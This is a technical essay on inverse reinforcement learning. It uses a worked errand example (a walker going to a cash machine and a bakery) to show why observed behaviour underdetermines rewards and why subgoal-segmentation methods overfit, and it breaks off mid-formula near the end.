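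Let τ be the number of steps the walker takes to reach the machine for the first time. The walker collects nothing on the way, and from the moment of arrival they can expect V(machine). For any way of walking, the value of an earlier place s is therefore

V(s) = E[γ^τ | s] × V(machine)

The person's route to the machine affects only the first factor, the expected discount to first arrival, because they arrive in the same state whichever way they came. What they want affects only the second factor, V(machine). As long as V(machine) is positive, the best policy before the machine is the one that maximizes the first factor, so someone who wants bread and someone who wants cash should both get there quickly.

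For a person who wants only bread, V(machine) is 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90. If the person instead wants only cash, with a single reward of 5.90 for reaching the machine and nothing afterwards, V(machine) is still 5.90, so every action before the machine keeps its Q-value. The softmax rule depends only on Q-values, so the probability of each action, including mistakes, is also the same. Two steps from the machine on a straight street, going on has a Q-value of 4.78, staying put 4.30 and turning back 3.87. At β = 1, the walker in both cases goes on 49% of the time, stays put 31% and turns back 20%.

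Many mixtures of the two wants give the same percentages. If taking the cash is worth x and the bread is worth y, the walk to the machine depends only on

V(machine) = x + 0.59y

A person who values the cash at 2.95 and the bread at 5 walks the same way as the other two. So does a person who dislikes using the machine, giving it a value of −1, and values the bread at 11.69. A reward of 0.59 for every step at the machine, the kind that Michini and How's algorithm assigns, also produces the same walk if the person can stay there forever.

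The observer can't determine even V(machine) without knowing β, the coefficient for how reliably the person chooses the best action. Halving the reward halves every Q-value before the machine, and doubling β then restores the original percentages. A reward of 2.95 with β = 2 therefore predicts the same walk as a reward of 5.90 with β = 1, so the observer can infer only the product of reward and β from the first leg. Under the rescaled rule of Šošić and colleagues, the size of the reward has no effect on the predicted choices.

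### Moving a reward along the path

Moving the reward from the bakery to the machine is an example of potential-based shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced this method for adding rewards that help an agent learn. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the idea of shaping goes back to Skinner's 1938 work on guiding animals toward complex behaviour through simple steps, and Porteus established a similar mathematical result in 1975.

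The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains γ times a state's potential on entering it and loses the full potential on leaving it a step later. After discounting, the loss equals the gain, so everything along a path cancels except the potential of the starting state. This lowers the Q-value of every action at s by the same amount, Φ(s), and so changes neither the best policy nor the softmax probabilities. Stepping away from the machine and coming back earns nothing overall, unlike hitting the same targets again in the boat-racing game. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards that don't have this form.

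The bread's reward moves to the machine if Φ is zero before the machine and equals the bread lover's value function from the machine onward. The step onto the machine then earns 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31, which is worth the same as 5.90 on arrival. At the bakery, the lost potential of 10 cancels the reward of 10. In between, steps toward the bakery earn nothing and wasted steps bring a penalty, such as 0.59 for staying at the machine. Someone with these rewards wants cash, gets nothing from bread and dislikes any delay in reaching the bakery. That person would behave like the bread lover throughout the errand, including after the machine.

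If Φ equals the value function everywhere, the reward for each step is its advantage, which is zero for the best steps and negative for all others. Two steps before the machine, the reward is −0.48 for staying put and −0.91 for turning back. According to the course notes, the value function of the new problem is zero everywhere. Shaping has turned one distant reward into a reward for each step, so a person who considered only the next step would choose just as well as one who planned the whole way to the bakery.

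Watching someone learn their way around may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner who receives shaping rewards with one who receives none but starts with Q-values based on the same potential. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. A newcomer who expects the machine to lead somewhere good could therefore learn the town the same way as one who enjoys getting closer to it.

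### What a complete record can identify

Suppose the observer knows the probability of every action in every state, how actions change the world, the discount factor and β. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that even this is not enough. The observer can choose any function v of the state, and the reward function

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

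will produce the observed policy and have v as its value function. A complete record of behaviour in one environment therefore puts no limit on the value function by itself.

Their theorem assumes a person who gets a small bonus for varying their choices, so its Q-values differ slightly from the ones used here. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that both versions of the softmax rule leave the same ambiguity about the reward. Part of this ambiguity is potential-based shaping. The rest arises when an action has uncertain results, because reward can move between the possible results as long as the average stays the same. If the machine works 80% of the time, a reward of 5 when the cash comes out is equivalent to a reward of 4 for every attempt, whether or not it works.

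The record has too few independent numbers to determine every reward. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities at each state must add up to 1, so the record supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. A street with nine places and three actions has 27 rewards but only 18 independent numbers, which leaves nine unknowns, one for each place.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives R = (1/β) log π, a reward function that scores each action only by how likely the person is to take it. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator of this kind. Rawat and Rust (2026) discuss the same reward function in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that connects IRL with a branch of economics that has worked on the problem since at least the early 1990s. The function fits the person's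 behaviour perfectly, although it generally differs from the true reward. According to Rawat and Rust, behaviour identifies only the differences between the Q-values of actions available in the same state.

These differences are still informative. As Skalse and Abate explain, an observer with the right softmax model will infer a reward function that ranks every policy in that environment correctly. This supports the view that subgoals are enough for practical purposes, as long as the town stays the same. A person who never makes mistakes reveals less, because two reward functions can share a best policy and rank the others differently. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues to all changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

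The observer can learn more about the rewards by assuming that they depend only on the state. For predictable movements, Cao and colleagues prove that a complete record then identifies the reward function, apart from an added constant, if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the person could step to either of them from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. On a street where the walker can always go on, stay put or turn back, all the places are linked.

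But a model of the errand also has to record whether the walker has the cash. The walker can enter the states with cash only by going through the machine, and then stays in them until they buy the bread. This one-way step breaks the chain of links. Cao and colleagues give a rule for moving reward across such a break. With our numbers, it allows us to add 9 for taking the cash, subtract 1 for every step spent carrying it, and subtract 10 at the bakery.

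This turns the person who wants only bread into someone who enjoys getting cash, is nervous about carrying it and gets nothing from the bread. They hurry to the bakery to get rid of the money. At the machine, the 9 they gain minus the discounted cost of the four carrying steps is 5.90, the same as before. After the machine, every option is worth less by the same amount, so their choices there also match the bread lover's. Even with complete softmax behaviour over the whole errand and rewards that depend only on states, an observer can't tell which of the two people they are watching.

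The observer could rule out the nervous walker by assuming that standing still brings a reward of zero everywhere. Rawat and Rust show that knowing the reward for one action in each state beforehand makes the other rewards identifiable. They also warn that a model with a wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still predict behaviour wrongly under new conditions. Here, the observer would be assuming that people don't mind standing still with cash in their pockets, which is close to what the observer is trying to find out.

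An observer can infer even less from a record that stops at the machine. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the set of reward functions compatible with a demonstration, and the demonstration constrains choices only in states the person reaches. From the first leg, the observer can learn how V(machine) compares with the values of earlier places, but can't divide V(machine) between the machine and whatever comes next without knowing the value of the next place, which the first leg doesn't reveal.

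### When the match fails

The formula V(s) = E[γ^τ | s] × V(machine) rests on the assumption that the person must pass through the machine. Suppose the bakery starts taking cards while the walker is three steps from the machine, and a side street leads to the bakery in four steps. Someone who wants only bread now takes the side street, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56, compared with 4.30 for going by way of the machine. Someone who wants only cash keeps walking to the machine, which is still worth 4.30 to them, because the side street leads away from it.

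A choice of cash machines also breaks the assumption, which is why the bread lover in the town with two machines chose the one near the bakery. An observer could explain that choice without mentioning bread by assigning a reward of 5.31 to that machine and 3.49 to the one closer to the bread lover. These are the values of the two machines to someone who wants bread at home. The choice is evidence against a local reward for cash only if we assume that two machines dispensing the same notes should be assigned the same reward.

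The match also fails if V(machine) changes for one person and not the other. If the walker learns that the bakery is closed, V(machine) falls to zero for someone who wants only bread, and under the softmax rule they choose among their three actions at random. Someone who wants only cash still goes on 49% of the time. A deadline can have the same effect by leaving too little time to reach the bakery. Cao and colleagues prove that the way a person's choices change as time runs out can identify their reward function up to a constant, if their rewards stay the same, the errand has a known end, and the available routes vary enough. The observer also needs many records, to see choices made with different amounts of time left.

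The machine's value also depends on how patient the person is. With a discount factor of 0.8, it would be worth only 3.28 to the bread lover but still 5.90 to the cash lover. Cao and colleagues show that a reward can be identified up to a constant from two softmax policies for it, under different discount factors or different dynamics, if the two situations differ enough in how actions affect value. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two experts. Designing observations that use such differences is a separate problem.

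Some changes of this kind are consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues, whose shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. Their added reward depends on the state the person actually reaches, so it adjusts when the dynamics change. An observer, however, usually infers a reward for each state and action, averaged over what used to happen next. Rawat and Rust point out that once the transition probabilities change, added rewards averaged in this way no longer cancel, and reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well now predict different behaviour.

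### Watching the second leg

An observer can also keep watching after the walker leaves the machine. At β = 1, the people described so far go on toward their next stop with these probabilities:

| Person | Reward for taking the cash | Reward for the bread | Two steps before the machine | Two steps before the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only bread | 0 | 10 | 49% | 60% |
| Wants only cash | 5.90 | 0 | 49% | 33% |
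| Likes both | 2.95 | 5 | 49% | 47% |
| Dislikes the machine | −1 | 11.69 | 49% | 64% |
| Nervous about carrying cash | 9, then −1 a step | 0 | 49% | 60% |

Someone who wants only cash has no reason to continue to the bakery and chooses at random. A walker who goes straight there doesn't want only cash, but could still like both stops.

To tell whether the walker likes both cash and bread or wants only bread, the observer has to compare how decisive the walker is on the two legs. For the bread lover, the logarithm of the odds of going on rather than staying put is 0.48 two steps before the machine and 0.81 two steps before the bakery, a ratio of 0.59. In general the ratio is x/y + 0.59, so a ratio of exactly 0.59 means that taking the cash has no reward of its own. The observer doesn't need to know β, because it cancels in the ratio.

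The calculation depends on the person having one fixed reward function, with rewards only at the two stops. The nervous walker doesn't meet the second condition, and so looks like a bread lover. If the person's wants could also change at the machine, we could no longer use behaviour on one leg to narrow down the rewards behind the other.

The inferred liking for cash also depends on the discount factor the observer assumes. An observer who thought the bread lover's discount factor was 0.85 would expect a ratio of 0.44, and would explain the higher observed ratio by a liking for cash worth 1.47. An observer who assumed 0.95 would infer a dislike of 1.83. In this simple model, a long enough record would reveal the error, because the log odds should shrink by the true discount factor with each extra step of distance, but a few mornings of noisy walking probably wouldn't be enough.

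β cancels when it is the same everywhere, but people may be more reliable on familiar streets. Suppose the bread lover knows the way to the machine well and has β = 1.5 on the first leg but only 1 on the second. The ratio rises to 0.89, and the observer infers a liking for cash worth 2.95, even though the walker only knows the first leg better than the second.

### How much error an inference can tolerate

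Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions about how people choose are harmless. If the inferred reward only has to produce the best policy in the same environment, an observer can wrongly assume the softmax rule, as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. The walker who knows one street better meets this condition, so a robot could follow the right route even with the wrong idea about cash.

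Ranking all policies correctly is harder than identifying the best one. The softmax model can still guarantee a correct ranking if the observer has the wrong value of β, provided β doesn't vary from place to place, but not if the observer makes any other error about how the person chooses. With any such error, a model that assumes perfect choices can guarantee neither the ranking nor the best policy. If the observer has the discount factor or the dynamics wrong, none of the usual models can guarantee even the best policy.

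Skalse and Abate (2024) study how large the resulting errors can be. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of about 0.5 means that the functions are nearly unrelated. For the usual models, any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can result in a distance of 0.5 or more. Small errors in the observed action probabilities, which any finite record will contain, can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

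Shaping explains how a tiny error in the discount factor can matter. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and infers the bread reward plus a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 at the machine. The shaping term adds 900 when the person enters the machine and subtracts 1,000 when they leave a step later. Discounted at 0.9, the later subtraction is worth 900, so the two cancel and the extra term doesn't affect the fit. But if the person's discount factor is 0.89, the subtraction is worth only 890, and each visit to the machine appears to bring a net gain of 10, as much as the bread.

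This is a worst case. An observer who preferred small, simple rewards would never add such a term. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but they stress that the true reward must then be among those allowed. Skalse (2025) argues in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that more accurate models of choice can reduce the problem, but that no realistic model of people will ever be free of error.

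Single-state subgoals escape part of this difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm if only one transition carries a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best. On a street where every step goes as planned, someone with one place to reach takes the shortest route, however patient they are. An observer who sees only the route to the machine therefore can't use the person's patience to find out whether they are going there for the sake of a more distant reward.

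## How an unknown partition adds ambiguity and overfitting

The observer who compared the two legs of the errand already knew that the first leg ended at the cash machine. A segmenting method has to infer such divisions together with the rewards. This adds ambiguity, because more combinations of rewards predict the same behaviour. It also makes overfitting possible, because a model can fit the record better by adding groups that match nothing the person wanted.

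### How many numbers stay open

As on the circular street, a single fixed reward function leaves one number undetermined for each state, n in all. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this comes from the model, not from any particular method of estimating rewards.

Suppose the person has K reward functions, and the observer knows which one is active at each step and how the person would act everywhere under each. The observer can still reshape each function separately, which leaves K × n numbers undetermined.

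*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) lets the reward change at every step. The formula of Cao and colleagues then has a separate function for each step, vₜ for the current state and vₜ₊₁ for the next. The observer can choose these functions freely, except that v must be zero after the last step. A record of T steps therefore leaves T × n numbers undetermined.

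| Reward model | Circular street (9 places, 9 steps) | Mouse labyrinth (127 nodes, 500 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward | 9 | 127 |
| Three separate rewards | 27 | 381 |
| A reward that can change at every step | 81 | 63,500 |

Three is the number of rewards that Sheng and colleagues fitted to the labyrinth data.

The extra freedom can lead the observer to mistake a means for an end. The person who wants only bread has a reward of 10 at a bakery five steps past the cash machine. A single reward function that gives 5.90 for the cash and 10 for the bread doesn't fit this person's behaviour. It makes reaching the machine worth 11.81, so it predicts that they go on 65% of the time two steps before the machine, when they actually do so 49% of the time. If the observer fits the two legs separately, the same two rewards fit perfectly, because the model of the first leg no longer counts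 the bread. The observer would then conclude that the person likes cash more than half as much as bread, and no amount of further data on these two legs would correct the mistake.

A reward function fitted only to the first leg can also assign the bakery any reward, because behaviour puts no limit on the reward in situations that never arise, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves.

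### Counting the partitions

An observer can cut a walk of 50 steps into four runs in 49 × 48 × 47 / 6 = 18,424 ways, by choosing three of the 49 gaps between steps. If each run's subgoal can be any of 50 recorded places, each segmentation has 6.25 million possible sets of subgoals, which makes about 115 billion combinations of segmentation and subgoals. An observer who doesn't know the number of runs has 2⁴⁹ segmentations to consider, or about 563 trillion.

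Michini and How's algorithm doesn't require the actions in a group to be consecutive. Ten actions can then be grouped in 115,975 ways, and 50 actions in more than 10^47 ways.

Most of these groupings fit badly, so the counts mainly show how large the search is. The ambiguity comes from the groupings that fit equally well, and even a simple walk has several. On the circular street, the correct grouping puts the three steps of each leg together. But the last step to the machine is also on the shortest way to the bakery, so it has probability 0.8 whether the walker is heading for the machine or the bakery. Likewise, the last step to the bakery leads toward home, and the last step home leads toward the machine. Each of these three steps can belong to either of two groups, so eight groupings fit the walk equally well.

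The Chinese restaurant process doesn't help here, because it favours uneven groups. Six of the eight groupings have groups of two, three and four steps, and the prior makes each of them 1.5 times as likely as a grouping with three steps in every group. The correct grouping is one of the even ones, so it gets only one eleventh of the eight groupings' total probability.

A boundary that is one step off hardly matters for copying the route, but it matters more if we take it as the moment when the walker's wants changed. In Šošić and colleagues' recordings of a robot arm, both the original algorithm and the temporal version located the current subgoal much less accurately around the switching points, where the researchers' own labels were also least certain.

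Shehab and colleagues measured how much data it takes to find such switches. They simulated an agent on a grid of 25 squares whose reward changed at five random moments during 50 steps, and their algorithm looked for the fewest switches that could explain the behaviour. It found all five when they supplied the exact probability of every action, and again when they gave it 8 million simulated runs. With 200,000 runs, which is as many records as a person running one errand every morning would produce in about 550 years, it found only 1.1 on average.

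The method needs so much data partly because it estimates behaviour separately for every square at every step. Larger changes in reward would presumably be easier to detect. The method never reported more switches than there were, whereas one that simply looks for the best fit tends to report too many.

### A subgoal for every step

Splitting a group and choosing the best subgoal for each part can never make the fit worse. In the extreme case, the observer gives every action its own subgoal, one step ahead. If each step goes where the walker intends, every recorded action is the best way to reach its subgoal, and a high enough β brings its probability arbitrarily close to 1. A pause fits just as well if its subgoal is where the walker stood.

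The resulting list of subgoals just reproduces the person's route, including every wrong turn and stop at a kerb as well as the cash machine and the bakery. We can't learn from it which of these places the person wanted to reach, let alone which they wanted to reach for its own sake.

This kind of overfitting shows up when the model has to predict a new walk. Suppose the first morning's walk has ten steps, one of which is a pause at a corner to tie a shoelace. With the three correct subgoals, the pause has probability 0.1 and each of the other nine steps has probability 0.8. Giving every step its own subgoal raises the probability of the pause to 0.8, which makes the record eight times as likely.

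The next morning the shoelace stays tied, and the walker goes past the corner without pausing. The model with a subgoal for every step has one subgoal that fits pausing there and another that fits going on. If it treats them as equally likely, it gives going on a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.8 under the three subgoals. So the model that was eight times better on the first walk is 1.8 times worse on the second. It would do even worse on a side street the walker had never used, because a subgoal at the bakery would help somewhat in predicting the next step there, but subgoals one step ahead on another street would not.

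Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found this problem in practice in *Learning Options via Compression*. They studied methods that divide demonstrations into skills by making the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. The skills are policies with no reward attached, so the experiment tests only the partition. The researchers point out that one skill for a whole demonstration and one skill for each step can both reproduce the data perfectly.

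Jiang and colleagues used 2,000 demonstrations in which a simulated agent collected three objects in order on a ten-by-ten grid. The natural boundaries are the moments when the agent picks up an object. Two existing methods learned skills that lasted a single action. They found nearly all the natural boundaries, but only 19% of the boundaries they drew were natural ones. When the researchers required each skill to last at least three steps during training, that share rose to about 27%, but the methods missed nearly half of the natural boundaries.

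In a harder task, a new agent had to collect five objects and got a reward only for the complete set. Neither method's skills enabled it to earn any reward, though all the methods had reproduced the original demonstrations.

Boundaries that move between runs on the same data are another warning sign, and it would be unwise to read them as moments when a person's goal changed. In a simpler test, Jiang and colleagues used sequences of coloured frames built from patterns three frames long. Over five runs of one of these methods, an average of 87% of the boundaries it drew were correct, but the figure varied by about 19 percentage points between runs. A version that also penalised long descriptions fitted the data about equally well and got 99% right, with almost no variation.

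### Good fits to behaviour without subgoals

Testing a model on new data can show that it has only memorised a walk, but passing the test doesn't show that the person had the subgoals in the model. Šošić and colleagues note, without giving a rigorous proof, that the spatial version of their model can reproduce any fixed rule of behaviour that is best for some reward function, by giving every state its own subgoal. This flexibility is useful for prediction, but it also means that the model can fit people who have no subgoals.

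In a test of this kind, Michini and How chose six squares on their 20-by-20 grid and made the reward at every square a randomly weighted sum of its distances to those six. The demonstrator had this one reward function throughout. It gave five demonstrations of 15 actions each, all from the same starting square.

Both versions of the subgoal algorithm, one using single states and the other using features, reached the same minimum number of errors as the three methods that assume a single reward function. The subgoal algorithm and two of those methods needed at most 20 iterations, while the third method needed about 100. Michini and How reasonably present this as a good result for an algorithm whose assumptions the data didn't satisfy. It is also a warning for anyone trying to find out what a demonstrator wants, because the algorithm explained the behaviour with subgoals that the demonstrator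 didn't have.

The test couldn't reveal overfitting, because Michini and How counted errors only on the 75 recorded actions. Subgoals might have worked because the discount factor was 0.99, so the demonstrator had most to gain by reaching a high-reward part of the grid and staying there. To an observer, this looks much like heading for a subgoal.

Šošić and colleagues' random MDPs were a harder test because the learned policy was scored on every state, whether or not the demonstrator had visited it. The spatial version did well even when reward was spread over many states. With enough data, a method that models only the policy, without any goals, was also accurate. Accurate predictions in unvisited states therefore don't require the person to have subgoals or the model to include them.

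### What affects the number of subgoals

The number of subgoals an algorithm finds depends partly on how reliable it assumes the person to be. In the walk with the shoelace, suppose the nine other steps are already in their correct groups and η is 1. If the best action has probability 0.8, the pause has probability 0.1 under each existing subgoal, so the existing groups have a combined weight of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. A new group could have its subgoal at any of the nine places. The pause has probability 0.8 if that place is the corner itself and 0.1 if it is any of the other eight, for an average of 0.18. The model therefore puts the pause in a group of its own with probability 0.18/(0.9 + 0.18), or about 16%.

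With a higher β, so that the best action has probability 0.98 and each of the others 0.01, the figure rises to 57%. A walker who almost never makes a mistake most likely stopped at the corner because they wanted to be there. With a lower β, so that the best action has probability 0.5, the figure falls to 11%, and the pause is probably noise.

Šošić and colleagues observe that β strongly affects how finely the original algorithm divides a task, and that the algorithm has no criterion for choosing β.

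In an experiment with a remote-controlled car, the driver deliberately made right-hand turns of three different sizes, and a version of Michini and How's algorithm for continuous movement then looked for subgoals. It found one subgoal when the coefficient was below 10, about three when it was between 10 and 60, and more when it was above 60, because it then treated small irregularities in the driving as intentional.

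Three subgoals was correct only because the driver meant to make three kinds of turn. If the driver had been trying to make the same turn every time, one subgoal would have been correct, and the differences in size would have been the driver's mistakes. The car could have followed the same path in both cases.

### What affects where subgoals appear

A small example shows how strongly the original softmax rule can draw subgoals toward borders and corners.

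Suppose a person in a corner can always stay there. In an open square, a crowd pushes them onto a neighbouring square 30% of the time, and each attempt to return also fails 30% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of c per step, being in the corner is worth 10c and being in the open square about 7.3c. The softmax rule therefore assigns a higher probability to each step toward the goal when the goal is the corner. If a step toward the open square has probability 0.88 when there is only one alternative, the same step toward the corner has probability 0.94. After ten steps that lead equally toward both places, an observer who initially thought them equally likely to be the subgoal would think the corner 1.9 times as likely. The rescaled rule would treat the two places alike.

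The original rule also favours places near the end of the record, because discounting reduces the weight of anything farther away. If the recording stopped halfway to the bakery, the walker might seem to be heading for the corner where it stopped. In one of Šošić and colleagues' examples, a path led toward a region with three corridors. The rescaled rule gave high probability to every square in all three, since a subgoal in any of them would explain the path equally well. This result is less precise than a single square, but the path gives no grounds for choosing one.

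### Relabelled groups and rival partitions

Some partitions differ only in how their groups are numbered, which is harmless. If an algorithm assigns number 1 to the machine's group and 2 to the bakery's on one run, then swaps the numbers on the next, both results describe the walk in the same way. Three groups can be numbered in six ways, and four in 24. Michini and How point out that the posterior distribution therefore has several equally good peaks, and that the algorithm has to find only one.

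Rival partitions can instead attribute different goals to the person. Šošić and colleagues give the example of someone who heads for a distant goal, gets distracted and then returns to the original plan. On the errand, the walker might set off for the bakery, cross the road to look in a shop window and then carry on, with the recording ending before they arrive. If a subgoal can be anywhere in town, two are enough to explain the whole recording. The window explains the detour, and the bakery explains the stretches before and after it.

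Michini and How's algorithm allows subgoals only at places the demonstrator visited, which rules out the bakery. It might instead assign the first stretch a subgoal where the walker crossed the road and the last stretch a subgoal where the recording stopped. The walker would then appear to have a series of short-lived goals, whereas including the bakery as a possible subgoal would make them appear to have one goal that survives an interruption. Michini and How introduced the restriction to save computation, not because of evidence about how long people's goals last.

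## What priors and model selection can and cannot correct

Researchers constrain models that could otherwise give every step its own subgoal. They make extra groups improbable, limit where subgoals can be, look for the fewest changes of reward, or test models on held-out behaviour. These controls can stop an algorithm from treating noise as a goal, but it is much less clear that they can help it distinguish means from ends.

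### The cost of another group

In Michini and How's algorithm, the restraint comes mainly from the Chinese restaurant process (CRP). Multiplying its probabilities together gives the prior probability of a whole grouping of n actions into K groups:

P(z) = ηᴷ × Π (nⱼ − 1)! / [η(η + 1) … (η + n − 1)]

where the product runs over the groups. With η at 1, the probability that ten actions form a single group is 9!/10!, or 1 in 10. The probability of any given split into two fives is 4! × 4!/10!, or 1 in 6,300. One group is therefore 630 times likelier than that split before we consider how well either fits. The second group also needs a subgoal, and if there are ten places where it could be, the factor rises to 6,300.

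A real change of direction easily outweighs the prior's penalty for adding a subgoal. Suppose, as on the circular street, that an action has probability 0.8 under the right subgoal and 0.1 under the wrong one. If five of the ten actions suit only a second subgoal, dividing the actions between two subgoals makes the record 8⁵ = 32,768 times as likely. Giving a single stray action its own group lowers the prior probability by a factor of 9 × 10 = 90 and raises the likelihood only by a factor of 8, so one wrong turn doesn't justify a new subgoal.

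The walker's reason for going to the cash machine doesn't affect how priors and model selection divide the walk. A person who wants only bread and a person who likes both stops will each go to the machine and then to the bakery, so dividing the walk at the machine improves the fit and incurs the same penalty in both cases. Even an algorithm that works perfectly will return three subgoals for a person with one terminal goal.

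The prior also favours more groups in longer records. At η = 1, the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.8 for the nine steps of one errand and 7.5 for 1,000 steps. But a person who walks the same errand for four months still has the same three stops.

### Why more data may not correct the count

Even a very long record may not overcome the prior. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) applies a CRP mixture model to data from a single normal distribution and proves that the inferred probability that there is one group goes to zero as the data grow. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves that, for a wide range of models, the inferred number of groups does not converge to the true number if η is fixed.

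The growth in the expected number of groups is not the main reason. Splitting one particular action off from a group of n makes the grouping n − 1 times less likely, but there are n actions to choose from. When η = 1, a single group has prior probability 1/n, while the groupings that split off one action total 1/(n − 1), which is slightly more.

The fit doesn't penalize these groupings enough either. In our example, every action has a probability between 0.1 and 0.8 under any subgoal, so moving one action into its own group makes the record at most eight times less likely. Together, the groupings with one action split off are always at least an eighth as probable as the single group. The probability of a single group therefore can't exceed 8/9, or 89%, even if the person has headed for the same place every day for years. With ten possible places, merging groups that share a subgoal raises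 this limit only to about 90%.

Most of the theorem's conditions carry over to IRL. The actions don't have to be independent, and a finite set of actions is one of the easiest cases. The softmax rule gives every action some probability under every subgoal. Miller and Harrison assume a continuous range of parameters, whereas one-place subgoals come from a finite list, but the calculation above doesn't require a continuous range. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), which generalizes the theorem, points out that one of its two conditions concerns only the prior over partitions. A CRP with a fixed η meets that condition whatever the person does.

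The damage is limited because the theorem concerns the number of groups, not which actions belong together, as *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (2016) notes. The extra groups are also usually tiny. Reporting only the most frequent grouping, as Michini and How do, helps because any particular stray group becomes less likely as the record grows. An observer could ignore tiny groups, but Miller and Harrison note that it is unclear what model would justify this. Ignoring them could also discard the stop that matters most to a walker on an errand, since that stop may take only one step.

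Another remedy is to give η its own prior, so that the data can influence it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that this can restore the correct count, with η shrinking toward zero as the data grow. Their general proof requires groups whose data can't overlap. Under the softmax rule, someone heading for the machine sometimes steps toward the bakery by mistake, so the groups always overlap and the proof doesn't apply, though the remedy might still work.

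Miller and Harrison recommend replacing the CRP with a prior on the number of groups. As the amount of data grows, this gives the correct count if the model of each group is exactly right. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the model is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as data are added. In one simulation, they drew 99% of the data from a mixture of two normal distributions and 1% from a different kind of distribution, and the inferred number of groups kept growing. With gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, they inferred the accepted number of cell types from a sample of 100 cells, then more and more types from larger samples.

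The softmax rule is surely at least slightly inaccurate for people, but this theorem is harder to apply to subgoals. It requires that a mixture of enough groups can match the real data as closely as we like, and that no two mixtures make the same predictions. One-place subgoals generally meet neither condition. A finite list of places allows only a limited range of behaviour, and under the rescaled choice rule of Šošić and colleagues, a subgoal at the machine and one just beyond it predict the same walk to the machine. The finite list also limits the number of distinct subgoals, so it can't grow forever. Cai and colleagues also show that when researchers cap the number of groups, the inferred number typically settles at the cap. For the errand, that would mean a subgoal at every place the walker visited, but nobody has proved that this happens. An observer can run the algorithm on ten mornings,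 then on 100 and 1,000, and distrust a count that keeps rising.

### Subgoals only where the person has been

Michini and How point out that any behaviour is optimal under a reward that is the same everywhere. Allowing only subgoals that are single places rules out that reward. It also prevents the observer from inferring that a person likes both stops or is nervous about carrying cash, because the observer can choose only from a list of places.

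Suppose a recording covers three steps from home to the machine and ends with a pause there. Of the four places the walker visited, only the machine fits all three steps and the pause. The answer is unique mainly because the prior excludes the alternatives. It gives the bakery a probability of zero, which no number of similar recordings can raise.

Michini and How justify the restriction by assuming that the demonstrator reaches every subgoal during the demonstration. That is reasonable for the steps of a completed task, but it excludes any end the person hasn't reached when the recording stops. If there is such an end, the last recorded stop would be a means to it. The restriction also saves computation, though they could have solved the MDP for every square on their 400-square grid. That may not be practical in a much larger environment.

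Even with the bakery on the list, the algorithm can infer the wrong subgoal, because the prior also gives every subgoal the same reward. In the earlier example, the bakery is five steps beyond the machine. If any subgoal is worth 10, received once, then at β = 1 a person two steps from the machine goes on 60% of the time if the machine is the subgoal and 49% if the bakery is. A long record is enough to distinguish these rates. But someone who wants only cash and values it at 5.90 also goes on 49% of the time, so the algorithm would infer that they were heading for the bakery. Someone who wants only bread and values it at 16.94 goes on 60% of the time, so the algorithm would infer that they wanted the machine. In both cases, it would assign high probability to the wrong subgoal.

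### As few changes as possible

The fewest-switches algorithm of Shehab and colleagues takes as input the probability of every action in every state at every step. For any stretch of time, it can use a set of linear equations to test whether one unchanging reward could have produced those probabilities.

The algorithm works backward from the last step. It extends the final stretch as far back as one reward can explain, marks a switch there, and begins the next stretch. It finds each switch by repeatedly halving the range where the switch could be, which takes about six tests per switch for a 50-step record. Always taking the longest available stretch guarantees the fewest stretches here, although the same strategy can fail in many other problems. No other solution can place its last switch any earlier, or its second-to-last, and so on, so none can cover the record with fewer stretches.

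The argument has one delicate point. The behaviour in each stretch depends on the value the person expects when the stretch ends, and the algorithm has already fixed that value by choosing a reward for the following stretch. A different choice might seem to let the earlier stretch extend further. Shehab and colleagues prove that it can't, although their printed proof changes the reward only at the last step of the stretch, which would itself be a switch. Potential-based shaping repairs the proof. If the value at the end of the stretch changes by δ(s), adding

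δ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) δ(s′)

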